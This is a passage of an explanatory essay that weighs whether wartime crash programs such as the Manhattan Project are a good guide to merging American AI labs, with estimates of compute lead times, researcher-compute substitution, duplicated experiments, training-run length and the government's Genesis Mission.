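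Both figures assume that the money buys additional chips, which is doubtful. Two Korean companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Federal Reserve (2026) describes it as becoming a binding constraint. Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% two years later. Chip rental prices have risen about 30% in 2026, and Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. A government that spent $244 billion in this market would partly be outbidding the labs for the same chips, much as the Manhattan Project took materials that other weapons programs needed.

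Companies may still run short of money later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. If investors pulled back, public money would matter much more, because the trend it had to beat would be slower.

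### Lead times, test runs and Taiwan

Larger investments also take longer to complete. After Berg and Ho's calculation, Epoch AI estimated how the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, grows with the amount a lab invests in compute.

| Investment in compute | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
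| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. If OpenAI's compute, then worth about $15 billion, kept growing 2.2-fold a year in value, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that value around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold increase, so lead times would lengthen by only about two years. The rest of the five-year delay presumably comes from investors waiting to see the returns from one round before funding the next.

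The trend has so far been better than this forecast assumed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and investors have been willing to pay for very large projects before seeing returns. The slowdown may still come, since data centres take years to finish and most of the largest orders are recent.

Lead times are probably the best argument for a government program in AI. Part of the delay comes from financial caution, which a government could overcome by investing at risk in factories and power plants, as it did at Hanford. Companies can sometimes do this too. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten the schedule but says there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save. Even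 a government would have to wait 12 to 18 months for chipmaking machines. None of this requires the labs to merge, since a government can order a factory while the companies using its chips stay separate.

The need for test runs would also limit the merged project. Berg and Ho suggest that having to test at each new size may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. The jump from Grok 3 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 500-fold. If developers were willing to increase the size tenfold each time, they would need three runs. At 100 days each, the runs would take ten of the 30 months between mid-2025 and the end of 2027, leaving 20 months to analyze the results and fix any problems. The schedule was possible but left little room for a failure, and half of the 30 months have now passed without a national project.

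The other main caveat is war over Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Berg and Ho note that the crisis most likely to start a national AI project could also cut off its supply of chips. They add that a war might make the government push harder. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, so such a war might widen the American lead while slowing both countries.

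It would also make a merger more valuable. When new chips arrive quickly, an independent lab reaches the merged lab's size within a year or so by buying more. If deliveries stopped, g in the formula would fall towards 1 and the time gained would grow without limit, because no separate lab could reach that size. Pooling the chips already in the country would then be the only way to do a much larger run.

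## Whether the precedents transfer to AI research

Pooling American chips could bring forward a very large training run by about a year, but a larger run is not itself a discovery. Developers also need better training methods, which they find through research. The wartime programs are good evidence about AI research only if its remaining problems resemble the ones that money, parallel plants and a single command solved in the 1940s.

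### The case that they do

People who think the precedents apply point first to the chip factories, data centers and power plants that a frontier model needs. The Manhattan Project saved much time by building plants before the science was finished, and a government could do the same for AI by ordering factories and power plants before any company was ready to pay for them.

Public authority might help as much as public money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers have lost projects worth $85 billion. Unlike a company, a national program with emergency powers could overrule some of these objections.

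The rest of the case for pooling is that rivals duplicate work. Frontier labs keep their best methods secret, so each probably tests ideas that another has already tried and dropped. A merged lab would run each experiment once and tell everyone the result.

Those who hold this view also think a short lead could matter a great deal. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems will help make better AI systems. If he is right, the year that pooling might save could produce an advantage that lasts much longer than a year.

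### The case that they do not

Critics reply that AI research has no clear endpoint, whereas a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and Apollo ended when the astronauts came home. People who want to build AGI disagree about what would count as success. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI that helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for AI that does so without people.

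AI also has plenty of private funding, whereas only the government would have paid for Hanford. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate that frontier AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Some of these writers work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have a stake in the subject.

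The last objection is that a lack of ideas limits AI progress. METR examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. At that rate, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

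A larger budget would have paid for more attempts, but the contributors would still have had to work out which ones to make, and each record built on the one before.

### The bomb needed ideas too

Like AI research, the Manhattan Project began without an agreed design, and it later had to solve implosion, a new scientific problem. Describing the bomb as an industrial problem and AI as an intellectual one therefore exaggerates the difference, and an unsettled design doesn't rule out a crash program.

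AI engineers can scale up training compute and predict the gain in capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues report that the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, so a run ten times as large would score about 15 points more. If a merger of the five largest American labs multiplied the leader's training compute by 3.5, the score would rise by about eight points. That is half the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. The prediction may be too high, because larger models have usually had better methods as well.

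This regularity plays a similar role to the physics behind the bomb, because it gives the builders a reason to expect a return on a much larger plant. But Groves's physicists could say roughly what a given amount of uranium-235 would do to a city, whereas nobody knows which score corresponds to AGI. So the argument about the finish line holds up better than the argument about design.

The industrial comparison also needs a qualification, because a shortage of chip factories would not hold up the largest training runs right away. Factories take years to build, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that this delay limits growth in a lab's total stock of chips. A lab can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of the chips it already has.

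Dispersed research has also done better than the case for pooling implies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The gains came from companies, universities and volunteers with no common plan. A pooled effort might have done better, but there is none to compare.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

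AI labs test ideas by running experiments on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, and they cite similar proportions for Chinese companies. If good researchers need fewer experiments, gathering the best people in one place might speed up AI even without more chips. Otherwise, chips limit the pace of research as well as the size of the final run.

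Economists measure how easily firms can substitute compute for researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase their compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much a lab gains from adding more of the other.

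Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted the data to two models:

- **The raw-compute model** treats all research compute alike. It gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can easily replace compute.
- **The frontier-experiment model** counts the experiments that a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. The same chips buy fewer of these as models grow. It gives a σ of about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

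The results differ because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But models grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive, while the number of staff also grew.

The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always spent a third as much on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on research as on final training that year. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would not change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would. The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole period, and Whitfill and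 Wu warn that this could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong.

If the raw-compute model were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. Calculating compute prices another way lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, slightly below 1, which would make the inputs complements.

The table shows how much the disagreement matters if a lab multiplies its researchers while its compute for experiments stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weight at the start. Each entry is the lab's research effort relative to its effort before the increase.

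| Value of σ | 4 times the researchers | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 0.89 (raw compute, other prices) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 0 (frontier experiments) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A merger could increase the number of researchers about fourfold, and at that scale σ values of 2.58 and 0.89 imply similar gains. The gains differ greatly if AI systems multiply the number of researchers a hundredfold. If σ is zero, adding researchers brings no gain at any scale.

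A merger, however, combines chips as well as people. In both models, merging four equal labs, with all their researchers and research compute, gives four times the research effort of one lab, whatever σ is. The gain then depends on how the merged lab uses its chips.

Suppose each of the four labs has enough research compute for nine near-frontier experiments, so that together they have enough for 36. If the merged lab also makes its frontier model four times as large, each experiment needs four times the compute, and the lab can again run only nine. If the frontier-experiment model is right, the merged lab's ideas would then arrive no faster than those of a single separate lab. Berg and Ho's single enormous run would leave no compute for experiments while it lasted. The merged lab can therefore use its chips to get a much larger model soon or to speed up research, but not both.

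Research on how algorithms improve gives some support to the frontier-experiment model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that methods for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so a lab that tested it only at small scale might have undervalued it.

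Another possible explanation is that researchers chose to work on large-scale methods because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found other improvements. Developers can already predict the results of large runs from small ones to some extent, and might get better at it with more research.

Newer theoretical work leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but does not model that bottleneck. The evidence therefore doesn't support confident claims on either side. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could settle much of the question by giving different teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more easily, by asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or twice the compute.

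### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of this research themselves, so pooling chips also pools research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched human experts at today's running costs, one company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's chips could generate in a day by the amount a model writes on a task that takes a person a working day.

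If AI systems did the research, human talent would stop being the scarce input. Labs would have to divide their chips between running the AI researchers and running experiments. This has already begun on a small scale. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If the trend continues, pooling chips will matter more than gathering people.

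The value of a head start depends on whether better AI improves research fast enough to keep the process accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this from three numbers:

- the return to research, which is how much the efficiency of algorithms grows for each 1% of growth in research effort (about 1%);
- the growth in research effort from one extra point on the capabilities index (unknown);
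- the points gained when algorithms become more efficient (about 6.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm).

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is more than 1, so one extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a 16-point gain, or 9% a point. At that rate, the process would still need more people or chips to keep accelerating.

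The 9% is probably too high. It comes from employees' opinions of their own company's product. Surveyed technical workers elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the 9% to 2–4%. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research, based on human researchers alone. At 1.9 the threshold falls to 8%, slightly below the 9%. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is one Epoch AI estimate, the threshold is about 7%. METR's researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming.

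A merger would not change this test, which depends on percentage responses and not on a lab's size. But it would make the result matter more, because the merged lab's head start would contain more and more progress if acceleration were self-sustaining and would not grow otherwise. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and the return stayed at the estimated level, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a one-month lead would equal ten months of progress at today's pace.

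The best reason to doubt that the wartime savings are a guide to AI is that AI could help design its successors, while a bomb that arrived a year early did not by itself make the next one easier to design. This feedback is also the least tested part of the argument. The calculation assumes no limits from compute or data, and in two of the three fields it uses, the 90% range for the return to research includes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

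### How much do the labs repeat each other's work?

Nobody outside the labs knows how many of their experiments duplicate another lab's, and perhaps nobody inside them does either. The number could be large. If four equal labs each spend 90 units of compute on experiments, and a quarter of all the experiments are repeats, merging the labs would free 90 units, enough to run as many new experiments as one of the original labs ran.

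The NanoGPT contributors' account suggests that rival labs might be wasting effort by repeating each other's failed experiments. If most research time goes into ideas that fail, secrecy about failures wastes more effort than secrecy about successes, because rivals can often see a success in the finished product.

The final training runs are easier to count. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would exist by the start of 2027, compared with one in February 2025. The models differ in purpose and quality, but the projection suggests that many companies train rather similar systems. If OpenAI is typical, though, final runs are a small part of research spending, so avoiding duplicate runs would free few chips.

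Estimates of λ, the returns to parallel effort, might show how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Those that Chan and colleagues use give an average λ of 1.40, so merging four labs that had shared nothing would make research about seven times as fast, compared with twice as fast at a λ of 0.5. That is hard to believe, because the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly and count researchers by the number of people who published papers in the field, so some of the gains attributed to researchers probably came from more chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1, which seems more sensible, but they don't estimate it.

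The time rivals take to catch up is another clue. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a four-month lead is equivalent to training with 2.3 times as much compute.

Such a short lag could mean that results spread quickly between developers, so the labs already have much of what a merger would give them. It could also mean that the labs are making the same discoveries separately, in which case a merger would save a lot of repeated work.

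The developers' resources help to tell these explanations apart. A company that keeps up with the leader on far fewer chips is probably learning from others, since it couldn't repeat all their experiments. That seems the more likely explanation for the leading developers of open models, which probably have much less compute than OpenAI or Google. It may not hold between the largest labs, which have enough chips to repeat each other's work.

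AI products reveal more than weapons do. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that the nuclear world has no equivalent of releasing a usable and improvable capability to the public. The Soviet Union had to rely on spies for details of the American bomb.

Even if results spread within four months, a leading lab gains little when a rival copies its work. It would gain only from rivals' discoveries that it has missed, and the four-month lag doesn't measure those. An agreement to share failed experiments could replace a merger here too, but the labs would have to trust each other to report honestly, and a single employer can more easily require honest reporting.

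A government AI project might not share its results freely either, because concern about stolen models could lead it to adopt rules like the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation. Chan and colleagues already recommend that governments consider keeping some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection.

### One plan or many

Researchers keep starting new labs, which suggests that some of them think the large companies are neglecting good ideas. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It has raised about $8 billion, and safe superintelligence is its only goal and only planned product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer,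 raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab.

A merged project might have employed these people, but it would probably not have paid for 29 separate plans. A new lab can continue with an approach that a large company has dropped, as the Navy did with thermal diffusion after the Manhattan Project's leaders rejected it.

But the number of labs is a crude measure of the range of ideas. Several of the 29 may be trying the same thing, and investors may have backed famous founders more than new methods. Fewer than 35% of the labs, at most ten, had released a commercial product that customers could judge. Only slightly more than half had published any code, which limits how much others can learn from the rest.

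The new labs' $23 billion is small beside the frontier labs' budgets, and is about 4% of Goldman Sachs's estimate of American AI investment in 2026 alone. If ideas need testing at frontier scale, many of the new labs won't be able to test theirs. This is the best argument for a public program that supports varied research, because the government could give small labs time on a large cluster without telling them what to study.

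Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest another reason to value separate human teams. They compare an AI system that improves an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low fruit. If AI systems soon make the easy improvements everywhere, further progress will depend on unusual ideas that they can't find. A single plan is a poor way to find such ideas unless its managers deliberately fund approaches they don't believe in.

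Merging labs also replaces several sets of managers with one. Suppose four labs have equal resources, but differences in management make their pace vary by a standard deviation of 30%. On average, the fastest will be about 31% faster than the mean. If λ is 0.5, merging four labs that can already use half of each other's work makes research 26% faster. A merged lab with average managers would therefore be slightly slower than the fastest separate lab.

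The numbers are invented, but the Army's slow start on the bomb before Groves took command shows that the choice of manager matters. A government that chose well could keep both advantages. A company that chooses badly loses its place to a rival, but a national project would have no rival at home to show that its managers were slow.

### Can serial training runs be shortened?

Training runs are among the clearest serial steps in AI, because a lab can't learn everything from a model until training is finished. Chan and colleagues say runs can now take three months or more. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to train longer.

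If pooling gave a lab 3.5 times as many chips, a nine-month training run would take about 11 weeks with perfect scaling and longer in practice. The lab could instead train for the full nine months and get a model with 3.5 times the compute. Berg and Ho's calculation assumes the lab trains the larger model, so it doesn't count any time saved by a shorter run.

Developers can get around the wait without merging. They can repeatedly improve a finished model with cheaper further training, or find methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Nobody knows how much progress these approaches can produce.

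The time between runs matters too. Suppose a new generation takes a year, with three months for the final run, five months of research that a lab can divide among more people and chips, and four months of tests and decisions that must happen in order. Making the run and the divisible research 3.5 times as fast would cut the year to 6.3 months. The lab would be only 1.9 times as fast overall, even if the larger staff caused no waste.

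Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies the same idea to AI that improves itself. The usual models assume that very many AI researchers can work usefully at the same time. Limits on parallel work would weaken the feedback loop, even if each researcher were excellent. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models only on industries that grew by a few percent a year. Serial steps are a reason to expect a pooled AI project to save less time than its share of chips suggests.

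### AI and the five conditions for a mission

Whether AI meets D'Souza and colleagues' conditions for a crash program depends on whether the program is meant to build computing capacity or to find better methods.

| Condition | Building chips, power and data centres | Finding better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Large, and a top national priority | Large, but the government leaves most of the spending to companies | Large, but public spending is small beside that of the labs |
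| Urgent | Yes, if a rival is close or a short lead is worth a lot | The same |
| Needs unusual coordination | Yes: power grids, permits and chip factories | Not clearly: labs could agree to share results |
| Someone can describe the finished product | Yes: a given amount of computing power by a given date | No: nobody agrees on what counts as AGI |
| Companies would not pay enough, or soon enough | Only for factories and power plants needed years ahead | Mostly not: even labs with no product have raised billions |

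Building AI capacity meets most of the conditions that held in the wartime programs, at least for the slowest parts of the supply chain. The search for better methods has no defined end product, and it probably doesn't lack private money either. The wartime precedents therefore offer fair support for a public program to build power plants and chip factories, but much weaker support for merging the labs' research.

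The urgency condition is the most disputed. During the pandemic, every week of delay meant more deaths. The harm from getting AGI a year later would depend on whether a rival got it first, what that rival did with it, and how safe the first systems were. Chan and colleagues worry that very fast progress would leave society too little time to adapt, and suggest that governments prepare ways to pace it. If they are right, getting AGI a year sooner could do more harm than good, which was not true of a vaccine.

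### The Genesis Mission

The US government had not merged any AI labs by the autumn of 2026, despite its officials' talk of a new Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission, which they liken to the original, is led by the Energy Department and pays for the use of AI in scientific research. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July and had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

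This resembles Vannevar Bush's wartime research office much more than Groves's organisation. Officials choose the problems centrally, and hundreds of universities, companies and laboratories do the work. Spending is also similar in today's dollars. But Bush's office at its height paid for a large part of American research, while $5 billion is less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

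The mission pools some money and some access to government computers, but not the frontier labs' chips, staff or results. It aims to speed up science with AI, not to build better AI. Even if it succeeds, it will be evidence about government contracts more than about mergers.

Private companies have gone further in pooling chips. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from a competitor without moving researchers, sharing methods or needing a central authority.

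Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants to change the contract system too. On the day he announced the Genesis funding, he released a report urging the government to give more research money to individual scientists and AI-ready systems instead of universities. Bush's office, by contrast, gave most of its contract money to a few universities.
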